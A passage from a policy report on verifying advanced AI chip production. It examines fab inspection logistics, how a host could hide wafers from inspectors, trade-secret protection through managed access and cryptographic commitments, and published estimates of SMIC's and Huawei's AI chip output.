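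During a freeze, the machines would also run out of wafers. A scanner that handles 160 wafers an hour gets through a full pod in about nine minutes, so three or four waiting pods would keep it busy for roughly half an hour. A fab that runs at full capacity can't make up the lost time later. The model fab finishes about 42 wafers an hour, so at an assumed price of $15,000 a wafer, each lost hour of production would cost about $600,000. Fourteen two-hour freezes a year would reduce annual output by about 0.3 percent.

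A two-hour freeze would probably ruin few wafers if the urgent pods kept moving. A freeze of eight hours or more would probably push many lots past their time limits, forcing the fab to repeat steps or scrap wafers. The threshold depends on each fab's recipes, so the host would have to discuss them with negotiators before they could set a maximum length for a freeze.

### Why a few days' notice would not let a fab finish

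Hosts usually want warning of a visit. A chemical plant can use a few days' notice to finish a batch and clean its pipes, but a fab can't finish a wafer that quickly. Suppose the model fab secretly made 300 wafers a month and took three months over each, so that 900 were in progress at any time. With five days' notice, which the chemical weapons inspectorate gives most plants, it could finish about 50 of them, leaving about 850 unfinished. Even if it rushed every hidden lot through in 26 days, it would have 260 hidden wafers in progress, and about 210 would remain when the inspectors arrived.

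The argument fails if inspectors give notice nearly as long as the time a wafer spends in the fab. With sixty days' notice, the fab could finish two thirds of the slower lots and all of the rushed ones. The argument also fails for a single hidden lot that is almost complete.

Advance notice of an inspection helps a cheating fab much more if the fab moves its undeclared wafers off site. A loaded pod weighs about 8 kilograms, so 36 would fit in a van, and a practised crew could load them in less than the two hours' warning that enrichment plants typically get. The fab would take the pods out at points in the recipe where the wafers can safely wait, store them in nitrogen and bring them back after the inspectors had left. It would lose perhaps a week of production time on those lots.

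Inspectors would therefore need to control the exits before anyone in the fab knew about the visit. Guards at a missile factory could look for something the size of a truck, but a wafer fits in a backpack, and a fab has thousands of workers and daily deliveries. Inspectors would need airport-style scanners for bags and boxes, and the right to open any container that could hold a 300-millimetre wafer. They would also have to stop movement in and out of neighbouring buildings, because large sites often connect their fabs by rail.

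The host could also disguise hidden wafers inside the building. It could give their pods the tags of declared lots, which inspectors would notice only if they found two pods with the same tag or opened one. Or it could put hidden wafers into partly empty pods of the same design. If the model fab's lots averaged 23 wafers instead of 25, its pods would have more than 6,000 empty slots. A wafer weighs about 130 grams, so inspectors could detect extra ones by weighing a pod of known type and checking whether its weight matches the number of wafers listed.

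### Visits, resident inspectors or cameras

Scher and Thiergart put the number of plants that make cutting-edge AI chips at fewer than 20, so a calculation for 20 gives a rough ceiling on the number of inspectors needed. If a team of 12 visited each fab 14 times a year, and each visit took five working days including travel and paperwork, the inspectorate would need about 85 inspectors working 200 days a year. Keeping one post staffed day and night takes about five people, so having four resident inspectors on duty at all times would take about 21 staff per fab.

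| Arrangement | Staff for 20 fabs | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 unannounced visits a year | About 85 | A full count of pods each time | Wafers can leave between visits |
| Four residents always on duty | About 410 | Constant watch on exits, and a freeze at any hour | Cost, and inspectors who grow too close to their hosts |
| Remote cameras, one analyst on duty per four fabs | About 26, plus technicians | A continuous record of exits and stores | No view inside the pods, and the host can cut the link |

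Fourteen visits a year to each of 20 fabs would total 280. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia provided for 18 inspections a year, according to Wasil and colleagues. An inspectorate would need far fewer people if only two or three plants could make the chips an agreement covered, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated is the case for most AI chips outside China. Three plants would need about 60 resident inspectors.

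Cameras would work better alongside inspectors than in place of them. They could cover the exits, the mask store and the scrap area, and a long gap in the footage could trigger an immediate visit. Scher and colleagues mention in their notes on monitoring data centres that the International Atomic Energy Agency is increasingly adding round-the-clock surveillance to its inspections. They also cite American slaughterhouses, which may not operate unless government inspectors are present. Under a similar rule for fabs, a government could not expel the inspectors and openly carry on making chips.

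### Asking the staff

Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for checking claims, including those about chip production. Wasil and colleagues warn that a determined government might stop employees from contacting inspectors, so they suggest regular in-person interviews. If inspectors chose people at random every month, an employee with something to report would not attract attention by meeting them.

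If 50 of a fab's 2,000 employees knew about a hidden run and inspectors interviewed 30 people a month, the inspectors would have about a 53 percent chance each month of interviewing at least one of the 50. But if each of the 50 had only a 5 percent chance of telling the truth when interviewed, the inspectors would have about a 20 percent chance of hearing about the run within six months. They could improve the odds by asking narrow questions, such as which lots a technician worked on the previous Tuesday, and comparing the answers with the fab's records. Employees hiding the run would then need to learn a detailed false story and keep it consistent.

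Rewards and protection might make people more willing to talk. Wasil and colleagues propose legal support, anonymous channels and payments for confirmed information. They point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. Three people shared $83 million for helping to reveal that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money, a case the bank settled for $415 million in 2016. An inspectorate might collect no fines, so it would need a separate fund. If a state had ordered the hidden run, the inspectorate would also have to offer informants and their families a safe place to live, though few people could reach it.

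### The access governments and customers already have

Large customers, particularly those that supply carmakers, commonly send auditors into working fabs to check that the foundry follows the agreed process. An auditor may trace one lot of wafers through the records from start to finish. The foundry arranges the visit in advance and keeps other customers' products out of view. These auditors check the quality of the customer's own chips and have little reason to look for anyone else's.

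American officials go to China to check on exported goods. The International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide* describes these end-use checks as on-site verifications of a foreign party to a sale, before or after shipment. The officer confirms that the buyer is genuine and is complying with its licence. In a fab, the officer would find out where a machine is and what it is for, which is much easier than working out how many wafers it has processed.

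The Chinese government allowed no such visits for more than two years, according to Kevin Kurland, an American export enforcement official quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted a policy that let it move a company from its list of firms it could not verify to the Entity List, which restricts access to American technology, if the company still blocked a check after 60 days. Officials completed more than 130 checks in China over the next year. The threat of losing supplies seems to have worked, but a fab that used all 60 days could have finished most of its hidden wafers.

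The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reports that BIS selected 174 exports to China and Hong Kong, about 0.01 percent of the total, for checks after shipment in the 2024 fiscal year. Of the 642 it selected over five years, 99 were still open in its database. Officers had never carried out 23 of those, which BIS managers did not know until the auditors told them. When a site restricts access, officials record the result as "unverified" rather than as a violation. A fab inspectorate would need a similar category, with its own consequences, for visits in which the host refused to stop transport or open a pod.

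The closest thing to an inspection agreement for fabs was the validated end-user programme, which BIS created in 2007. It let approved factories in China and India receive listed American goods without a licence for each shipment. *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* requires applicants to sign a statement agreeing to on-site reviews, and officials could also ask to see their records. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC had approved plants in China. There seems to be no public record of how often American officials visited them or what they saw.

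In August 2025 the government called the programme a loophole and ended it for these companies. BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed Samsung's plant and two SK Hynix plants from the programme, including one in Dalian that SK Hynix had acquired from Intel. BIS expected the change to bring about 1,000 extra licence applications a year. TSMC said its Nanjing plant would lose its status on the same date as the others, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*.

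Annual licences replaced the old approvals. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK hynix 2026 licenses for chipmaking tool shipments* reported the two Korean companies' permits, and DIGITIMES reported one for TSMC in Nanjing. Under what BIS (2026) calls a "Fab License", the fab holds the licence and its suppliers ship under it. BIS said in *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) that it intended to approve what the existing fabs needed to operate, but not expansions or technology upgrades. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* describes the fabs' capacity and technology level as controlled.

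The United States therefore now tries to limit the capacity of particular fabs in China, mainly by controlling their supplies. This can stop a fab from adding machines, but it does not show officials what the existing machines print. It also mixes verification with commercial bargaining. Wang (2026), in *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan*, reported in November that Washington was holding back approval for American equipment at SK Hynix's Dalian plant, which put the company's planned investment in New York under pressure.

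## Could foundries keep their trade secrets under inspection?

An inspector who counts pods, photographs wafers and copies machine logs would see things that a foundry hides from its competitors, its customers or a foreign government. The seriousness of this objection depends on whether inspectors need to see each secret and who could use it to do harm.

| Secret | Who could exploit it | Would inspectors need it? |
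|---|---|---|
| Process recipes (gases, temperatures, timings, order of steps) | Rival foundries, equipment makers | Hardly ever |
| Yield | Rival foundries, customers bargaining over price | Yes, for AI dies |
| Customers' names and order volumes | Customers' competitors, governments enforcing sanctions | Names for AI chips, totals for the rest |
| Unreleased designs | Customers' competitors | Enough to tell an AI chip from another chip |
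| Military chips | Foreign armed forces and intelligence agencies | Enough to rule out an AI chip |
| Machines, spare parts and suppliers | Governments that impose sanctions, rival foundries | Number and type of the main machines |

Recipes, yields and unreleased designs are most valuable to other companies. An agreement could protect them much as commercial contracts do, by limiting who sees them and penalizing leaks. Equipment lists and details of military chips are most valuable to other states. Penalties would do little to protect these secrets, because the states a foundry's government fears might be members of the inspectorate, so they are safe only if inspectors never receive them. Customer lists belong in both groups, since competitors could use them to plan products and governments could use them to find companies evading export controls.

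### TSMC's case

The closest thing to a test of TSMC's position came during the chip shortage of 2021, when the US Commerce Department sent the industry a questionnaire. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) asked chipmakers to name the top three customers for each product with a large backlog and estimate each customer's share of sales. It also asked for stocks of finished and unfinished products and how long each phase of production took. Answers were voluntary, and the bureau promised not to publish anything companies properly marked as confidential.

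In September, the month the request went out, then commerce secretary Gina Raimondo warned that her department had other tools to compel answers if companies did not respond. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Refuses To Disclose Clients' Data to the U.S. Govt* quoted TSMC's general counsel, Sylvia Fang, as saying the company would "definitely not leak" sensitive information, especially about customers. Taiwan's economy minister promised to help companies that faced unreasonable demands. TSMC responded three days before the deadline. Caixin's *Chipmaker TSMC Assures Customer Confidentiality in Data Submission to Washington* (2021) reported that it filed two restricted documents and a public questionnaire, which gave the shares of chip types in its output but left out customer names, inventories and bottlenecks. TSMC said nothing in its response disclosed customer-specific information. FX Empire's *Taiwan's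 TSMC says it has responded to U.S. chip data request* reported that South Korea's two big memory makers also planned to withhold details.

The U.S. Department of Commerce received more than 150 responses to its request for information on the semiconductor supply chain. In *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022), it published medians, such as a fall in buyers' stocks of scarce chips from 40 days to less than five, and concluded that the main bottleneck was wafer production capacity. Totals and medians were therefore enough to answer the department's main question, but an inspectorate would need more detail because it would have to account for every design every month.

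The request TSMC resisted came from a friendly government that promised confidentiality, for a purpose TSMC said it wanted to help with. It would presumably resist more strongly if Chinese inspectors might read the answers. But since January 2025, the American foundry rule has required TSMC to pass on vetting information about some of the chip designers it serves, and the company has reportedly kept following the rule. TSMC seems willing to disclose facts about customers when the law requires it and its competitors to do so.

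A foundry's fear of losing process secrets has more evidence behind it. Chen Li-ming, a former yield engineer at TSMC, moved to the marketing division of Tokyo Electron Taiwan, which sells chipmaking machines to TSMC. From 2023 to 2025, he asked former colleagues for details of the two-nanometre process to help his new employer win more orders. Domino Theory's *Former TSMC Engineer Gets 10 Years for Chip Secrets Theft* reports that in August 2023 one colleague opened a file on a work laptop in a meeting room at TSMC's headquarters and let Chen photograph the screen with his phone, and that another did much the same at home in May 2025.

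TSMC noticed irregularities and reported the case in July 2025. In April 2026, a court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison and three other TSMC engineers to between two and six years (Taipei Times, 2026). Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* reports that the Supreme Court rejected the last appeals by former TSMC staff in July 2026, and that the court ordered Tokyo Electron Taiwan to pay NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury. Tokyo Electron said it had found no evidence that the technology had reached anyone else.

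Days before those sentences became final, prosecutors charged a former TSMC deputy manager, also surnamed Chen, in Taiwan's first case over core chip technology allegedly meant for use in China. He allegedly copied 21 documents to prove his expertise to Chinese backers of a new company, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan charges ex-TSMC employee over attempted tech leak to China*. AsiaOne's *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employee over alleged theft of trade secrets* reports that, according to prosecutors, TSMC discovered the copying and recovered all the documents.

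An inspectorate would need people who can tell a plausible yield from a false one, and yield engineers like Chen Li-ming are the obvious recruits. After leaving the inspectorate, they would most likely work for foundries or equipment makers. Banning phones would prevent photographs, but former inspectors could still pass on what they remembered. However, both TSMC leaks involved process documents, which inspectors would rarely need. TSMC also caught both leaks through internal checks, and it could monitor inspectors' use of its computers in the same way.

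### SMIC's case

SMIC does not seem to have said publicly how it would respond to inspection, so its likely response has to be inferred from its situation. The United States put it on the Entity List in December 2020, and export controls on chipmaking machines have tightened since. SMIC therefore has reason to worry about how a government would use accurate information about its fabs.

An inspector who read the serial numbers on SMIC's machines could help an export official trace each one to its seller. Maintenance records would show who still supplied spare parts. In the cleanroom, the inspector would also see which Chinese-made machines worked well enough for advanced chips, and where SMIC had no substitute for a foreign one. Any of these facts could guide the next round of sanctions. In December 2024, the Commerce Department added more than a hundred Chinese companies to the Entity List,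 many of them toolmakers.

TSMC would lose business if its secrets leaked, but SMIC could lose the ability to run its fab if the leak led to tighter sanctions. A promise not to use inspection findings for sanctions would reassure SMIC only a little, because officials cannot forget what they have read and could claim to have learned it elsewhere. Keeping sensitive details from inspectors would be safer. On their first visit, inspectors could fix their own sealed tag to each machine while the host covered the nameplates, and on later visits they could check the tags instead of serial numbers. They would still have to know which machines were scanners and how fast they ran, and anyone familiar with the industry can recognise many models by their shape and size. SMIC might accept the remaining exposure only if the agreement also relaxed some of the sanctions.

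### How managed access works

The chemical industry raised similar objections, and the Chemical Weapons Convention addressed them through managed access. OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* lets the inspectorate require "only the minimum amount of information and data necessary" for its work. Part X of the convention's verification annex contains the detailed rules for managing access during challenge inspections. Only specially designated inspectors may carry out challenge inspections, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. Acts Online's *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities* includes a provision that lets hosts apply the same access rules at ordinary chemical plants.

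Under Part X, the inspectors and the host negotiate how much access the inspectors get to each part of the site. The host may remove sensitive papers, log off computers and shroud equipment or displays. It may limit sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. It may also use random selective access, in which the inspectors choose a fixed number or percentage of the buildings and enter only those. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation. For example, it might lift part of a shroud or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway.

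In a fab, the rules might work like this:

| Check | Secret at risk | What the host could hide | What inspectors would still have to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting pods | Product names, which point to customers | Names, replaced with random codes | Every pod, and a list filed in advance |
| Opening pods | Die layouts | Circuits, by using a coarse camera | Wafer numbers and die size |
| Checking photomasks | Circuit patterns | Most of each plate, under a cover | Every code, and small random areas of some plates |
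| Copying machine logs | Recipes | Settings and sensor readings | Time, lot, machine and mask |
| Watching wafer tests | Yield, chip performance | Speed and power results | Pass or fail for each die |
| Imaging dies | The design | All but a few randomly chosen squares | Those squares, in a laboratory on the site |
| Walking the cleanroom | Suppliers, arrangement of the line | Screens and nameplates | The number of machines, and the inspectors' tags |
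| Interviewing staff | Anything employees know | Topics unrelated to production counts | Answers given in private |

A low-resolution camera would help protect unreleased designs. If it blurred everything smaller than half a millimetre, inspectors could still work out the die size from how often the pattern repeats across the wafer, but they would see at most vague patches where the largest circuit blocks are.

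Military chips would be harder to keep secret under inspection. Suppose the host wanted to exempt 60 of the model fab's 3,000 pods because they held chips for its armed forces. A hidden run of 300 wafers a month fills about 36 pods, so all of it would fit in the exempted pods. Inspectors could agree not to photograph those wafers in detail, but they would need to know at least the number of wafers and the size of the dies. A government that could not accept even that would have to make its military chips in a different fab that couldn't print advanced AI dies.

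Other parts of the chemical rules would be too lenient. During a challenge inspection, the host has up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country to let them inside the perimeter. Until then, inspectors may check vehicles leaving the site, but not people or private cars, either of which could carry wafers out of a fab. The convention also lets a representative of the host government sit in on interviews, which would discourage employees from revealing a production run the government had ordered.

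The two sides would also need a written agreement. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality rules (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site), agreements for individual plants must specify which areas inspectors may enter and how the site will store confidential information. The OPCW (1997) also adopted a policy that includes a system for classifying what inspectors bring back. Foundries would probably insist on keeping images and logs on site, in a cabinet that neither side could open alone.

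### Adding numbers without opening them

Managed access hides objects, and cryptography could do something similar for figures. A wafer balance depends on a total, so inspectors might confirm the total without learning how many wafers each customer ordered. They could use a commitment, a number that locks up another number. In a scheme that the cryptographer Torben Pedersen published in 1991, a fab would commit to a count of w wafers by choosing a secret random number r and filing:

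C = gʷ × hʳ mod p

Here p is a large prime number, g and h are fixed public numbers, and "mod p" means the remainder after division by p. Because r is random, nobody can learn anything about w from C. If p has hundreds of digits and nobody knows how g and h are related, no known method on an ordinary computer would let the fab find a different w and r that produce the same C, so it cannot change its figure later.

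The useful property is that multiplying commitments adds the numbers inside them:

C₁ × C₂ × C₃ = g^(w₁ + w₂ + w₃) × h^(r₁ + r₂ + r₃) mod p

Suppose the model fab's 30,000 monthly wafer starts belong to three customers. With wafers counted in thousands, and with tiny values that offer no security (p = 83, g = 4, h = 3), the figures would be:

| Customer | Wafers started (secret) | Random number (secret) | Commitment filed |
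|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip company | 10 | 14 | 75 |
| Phone company | 12 | 20 | 63 |
| Server company | 8 | 9 | 7 |

The fab files 75, 63 and 7. Assume the number of unfinished wafers is the same at the beginning and end of the month, so that the wafers started should equal the wafers that left, whether as shipments or as scrap. The check then takes four steps:

1. Inspectors at the exits count 30,000 wafers leaving.
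2. The fab reveals the sum of its three random numbers, 43, but none of them individually.
3. Inspectors multiply the commitments. 75 × 63 × 7 is 33,075, which leaves a remainder of 41 when divided by 83.
4. They calculate 4³⁰ × 3⁴³, which also leaves 41. The customer figures therefore add up to 30,000.

If the inspectors had counted 31,000 wafers, the last step would have given 81, and the fab would have had to explain the difference. Either way, the inspectors would not learn that the phone company had ordered 12,000.

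Each customer could also check its own entry. The fab would give the phone company the figure and random number behind its entry, 12 and 20, and the company would confirm that they produce 63. The fab could not then attribute a hidden run to an honest customer without that customer noticing. It could still invent a customer and assign it minus 1,000 wafers to cancel out 1,000 missing ones. Cryptographers prevent negative entries with a zero-knowledge proof, which here would show that the number is not below zero and reveal nothing else.

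The same method could protect yields. Inspectors could confirm that the model fab's 640,000 candidate AI dies equal its 287,500 working dies plus 352,500 rejects while all three figures stayed sealed. But they could not judge whether the yield was implausibly low. If they had also counted the AI pods and needed the number of working dies to track those dies, they could calculate the yield. For AI chips, the foundry would probably have to trust the inspectorate with its yield.

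Nobody appears to have tried this in a fab. A commitment, like the hash of a day's records, shows only that the fab has not changed its number since filing it. The arithmetic would still work if every figure were false. Only an independent count of the wafers, or confirmation from a customer who isn't helping the fab cheat, can show that the number was right. If SMIC and Huawei both wanted to hide a run, Huawei would confirm whatever SMIC had filed.

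Some information would also leak through the totals. If inspectors opened a separate total for AI wafers and the fab had only one AI customer, they would learn how much that customer had ordered. Two of the three customers could pool their figures and subtract them from a published total to find the third's. If a customer publicly moved to another foundry, the fall in the next total would show roughly how much the customer had been buying. An inspectorate would have to keep the totals private and limit how finely the fab divided them.

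### Machines that answer yes or no

Inspectors cannot learn from a total what is printed on a wafer. To check that, they could use an instrument that examines the wafer closely but reports only whether it matches a registered layout. Nuclear disarmament provides a precedent. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on ways to confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium without revealing the design of the weapon part inside. Prototypes measured the radiation behind an "information barrier" and showed only a green or red light. No government has used these prototypes to verify an agreement.

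In a fab, the inspection box would photograph a few small squares of a wafer, compare them with the registered layout, show a green light if they matched, and erase the pictures. The foundry would fear that the box kept a copy, and the inspectors would fear that the foundry had rigged it to show green. To address both fears, the two sides could build 20 boxes together, dismantle ten chosen at random and use the rest. If one side had rigged three of the boxes, all three would escape dismantling about 11 percent of the time. Inspectors would also test the boxes with a wafer they knew didn't match the registered layout.

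Inspectors could learn trade secrets even from yes-or-no answers if they could ask enough questions. Ten answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, so if inspectors could set the box's limit on die size themselves, they would soon find the exact size. The agreement would have to fix the questions in advance. It would also have to set out what happens after a red light, which shows that something is wrong but not what. The host might then have to uncover the wafer.

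*BlindMarket* (2026) proposes a system that lets the buyer and seller of a reusable circuit block verify it before the sale without exposing it or relying on a trusted third party. Inspectors might adapt the system to test whether a layout file contains a required circuit, but this would not show what the fab had printed.

### Who could hold the secrets?

A simpler arrangement would let a neutral body see the sensitive data and tell governments only its conclusions. Ilhan and colleagues favour such bodies for detecting tampering, and would reserve the strictest checks for the chips where an attack would do the most damage. A fab inspectorate could similarly check large dies closely and phone chips lightly.

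But a neutral body's staff could be bribed, and its archive would be an attractive target for intelligence services. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues suggest using a data centre that all parties have checked to run privacy-preserving calculations on sensitive records. They think a system for regulating AI computations could be ready within a few years of serious effort. Foundries could send their encrypted factory logs to such a centre, where agreed software would list the lots with discrepancies in their records. This would need far less computing power than checking AI training, but the foundry would still supply the logs and could falsify them.

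### Would disclosure costs sink an agreement?

Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026), an essay on monitoring AI training, makes the pessimistic case. It draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because access that reassures one side also reveals the other's vulnerabilities. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that needed on-site inspections to verify.

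Daley expects the problem to reinforce itself. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access, and the fear of spying grows. Better analysis of inspection data worsens the problem, because a rival can store the data and extract more from it later with better AI systems. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe found the problem more severe for technologies that are hard to tell apart from civilian ones and closely integrated into ordinary industry, a description that fits advanced fabs well.

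His answer is "filterability", meaning that inspectors should collect only evidence that can be separated from the secrets around it, and that the host should be able to check what they collected and kept. He thinks this would slow the cycle without ending it, and he doubts that anyone has shown it can work against a determined state. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI computing while protecting confidential data, but add that many of the necessary technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

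Wafer counts, pod positions and mask codes can be separated fairly cleanly from recipes, so inspectors could check quantities without learning how a chip is made. It is harder to identify a chip without seeing some of its design, but die size and a few randomly chosen squares of the die reveal very little of a circuit with billions of transistors. The trade-secret objection therefore looks weaker than foundries would probably claim, at least for TSMC. States have a stronger objection, because inspectors need to know how many scanners in a fab are working, and that number also shows how effective sanctions have been.

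Daley recommends joint technical trials before governments fix their positions, noting that scientists spent two decades testing methods later used for the nuclear test-ban treaty. A trial for fabs could be much quicker. A company could lend an older fab and hide a few extra lots in it, and one team would search for them under managed access. A second team would receive only the inspection data and try to work out the fab's customers, yields and suppliers. Negotiators would then have figures for how many hidden lots the inspectors missed and how much confidential information the inspection data revealed.

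## How well have outsiders estimated SMIC's advanced chip output?

SMIC has no foreign inspectors in its advanced fabs, but officials, researchers and journalists have published many estimates of how many AI chips it can make. These estimates are a rough guide to how well an inspectorate could do with no access. Neither SMIC nor Huawei, its main customer for these chips, publishes a count to check them against, so the estimates can be judged only by how far they differ and whether later evidence has shown any of them to be wrong.

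### What SMIC publishes

SMIC is a listed company and reports its results every quarter. The first two columns come from a summary by AnySilicon, and the third from World Journal's *中芯Q3報喜 獲利4.2億美元年增1.2倍*.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.51 billion | $3.01 billion | $3.19 billion |
| Wafers shipped (8-inch equivalents) | 2.51 million | 2.87 million | 3.03 million |
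| Utilisation | 93.1% | 93.7% | 97.3% |

SMIC's *Interim Report* (2026) counts each 12-inch (300-millimetre) wafer as 2.25 of the older 8-inch wafers, the ratio of their areas. SMIC's capacity at the end of September was 1.116 million 8-inch equivalents a month, or about 496,000 of the larger wafers. This total covers every kind of chip SMIC makes, and most are much simpler than AI processors.

According to DIGITIMES, SMIC stopped publishing the revenue share of its FinFET processes, which include 14 and seven nanometres, in the second quarter of 2020. In the first quarter of 2022 it dropped the breakdown by process altogether. It still divides its revenue by region, wafer size and type of product, but it has no product category for AI chips.

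Growth in SMIC's totals does not show that it is making more AI chips either. Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* put SMIC's capacity a year earlier at about 1.02 million wafers a month, so it has since added the equivalent of roughly 44,000 300-millimetre wafers a month. But SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said the second-quarter rise in shipments came mainly from chips other than central and graphics processors, according to The Standard's *Chinese chipmaker SMIC increases prices on strong AI demand*. For the third quarter, he pointed to power-control chips, specialty memory and controllers, according to Ma (2026), *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*.

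SMIC's published figures also don't match closely. Capacity multiplied by utilisation implies that SMIC processed about 3.2 million wafers in the third quarter, some 200,000 more than it shipped. The second quarter has a similar gap. The most likely cause is that SMIC defines the two figures differently, for example by counting wafers it never sells towards utilisation. But in 300-millimetre wafers, the gap is about 28,000 a month, which exceeds one estimate of China's total output of advanced wafers.

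SMIC's revenue allows a rough check on the larger estimates. According to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*, wafers brought in 95.9 percent of third-quarter revenue, or about $3.06 billion, and 300-millimetre wafers accounted for 78.9 percent of that. At an assumed price of $10,000 each, 60,000 seven-nanometre wafers a month would bring in $1.8 billion a quarter, or three quarters of SMIC's revenue from 300-millimetre wafers. That seems high for a company whose growth comes from simpler chips. At 20,000 a month, the share would be a quarter.

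### Working backwards from machines, products and memory

One method is to estimate output from the machines China has imported, as Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres did in an April 2026 report for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. ASML shipped 129 immersion scanners in 2024, the most capable type that does not use EUV light. Chinese companies accounted for 70 percent of sales, so the two assumed that these companies received about 90 of the scanners. Each could make at most 2.4 million exposures a year, and together they could sustain "several million" seven-nanometre wafer starts, presumably a year.

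That range is wide because it depends on what else the scanners have to print. Fedasiuk and Torres count more than 80 lithography steps in a seven-nanometre chip, about a dozen of which need two to four exposures. The 90 machines could finish about two million wafers a year if they printed every layer, or about six million if they printed only the hardest dozen. Both figures assume that the scanners never stop and that none of them prints memory or older chips, which also need immersion scanners. These are upper limits, many times higher than any estimate of what SMIC makes.

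Teardowns reveal a chip's manufacturing process and die size. When TechInsights opened Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, it found a 107-square-millimetre processor and concluded from features on the die that SMIC had made it on a seven-nanometre process. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a later teardown of a phone chip made on SMIC's improved N+3 process, which packs circuits more densely. An analyst can use the die size to calculate the number of candidate dies per wafer, but not how many wafers SMIC processed.

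Analysts can also estimate output from sales. Huawei's rival Cambricon, which also depends on SMIC, publishes its revenue, and an analyst can divide that by an average price to estimate how many chips it sold. The price is usually a guess, though. If a company earned $1 billion from chips that cost between $10,000 and $20,000, it sold between 50,000 and 100,000 of them. Sales also lag behind production by months and exclude any dies a company puts into storage.

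Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, worked from memory instead. It estimated how much memory Huawei could obtain from each source in 2026 and how many Ascend processors that would support:

- 750,000 of the 950PR model, which uses ordinary memory in place of HBM. This figure comes from a press report of Huawei's plans.
- 430,000 of the older 910C, using stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM.
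- 240,000 of the 950DT, using Chinese HBM.
- 80,000 more of the 950DT, using smuggled HBM.

The total of 1.5 million matches Huawei's expectation, as reported by the *Wall Street Journal*. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative because it inferred the quantity from unusual rises in two distributors' revenue.

Other figures come from unnamed people in the supply chain. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) relayed a claim that China as a whole made fewer than 20,000 wafers of relatively advanced chips and aimed for 100,000 within one to two years, with a further 500,000 by 2030. Reuters doesn't say what period these numbers cover. The first is almost certainly monthly, because 20,000 wafers a year would yield only about six million phone processors, even if none went to AI chips, and Huawei sells tens of millions of phones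 a year. If the 2030 target is also monthly, though, it would add about as much capacity as SMIC now has for chips of every kind.

### The estimates in one unit

The published figures count wafers, dies or finished chips. A 910C contains two dies, and the older 910B contains one. The table converts each figure into 300-millimetre wafers a month so that the figures can be compared. It assumes that SMIC made every die, which overstates SMIC's share.

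Epoch AI puts each 910C die at about 665 square millimetres, so a wafer holds about 80 candidate dies. The lower end of the range in the last column assumes a 40 percent yield, and the upper end assumes 20 percent. The 20 percent yield is close to what Epoch AI's reasoning implies. If SMIC's 137-square-millimetre phone processor had a yield of 70 percent, the same defect density would give 18 percent for a 910C die. The table also assumes that three quarters of chips survive packaging, a figure that industry sources gave CSIS, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*.

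Three more sources need introducing:

- Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce under secretary, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025).
- SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* estimated SMIC's advanced capacity in April 2025, and Patel and colleagues updated the figure for the same firm that September.
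- Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips* summarised Bloomberg's reporting on Huawei's plans for 2026.

| Estimate | Period | Published figure | Basis | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI chips only** | | | | |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 2024 | 507,000 chips | Dies and memory available | 1,800–3,500 |
| Kessler, June 2025 | 2025 | At most 200,000 chips | Not stated | At most 1,400–2,800 |
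| Patel and colleagues; Epoch AI; American Enterprise Institute | 2025 | 800,000–805,000 chips | Dies, memory, press reports | 5,000–10,000 |
| Particle.news, from Bloomberg | 2026 | Up to 1.6 million dies | Unnamed sources | 4,000–8,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 2026 | 1.5 million chips | Memory supply | 6,000–10,000 |
| White House officials, December 2025 | 2026 | "A few million" 910Cs, taken here as three million | Not stated | 21,000–42,000 |
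| **All advanced chips** | | | | |
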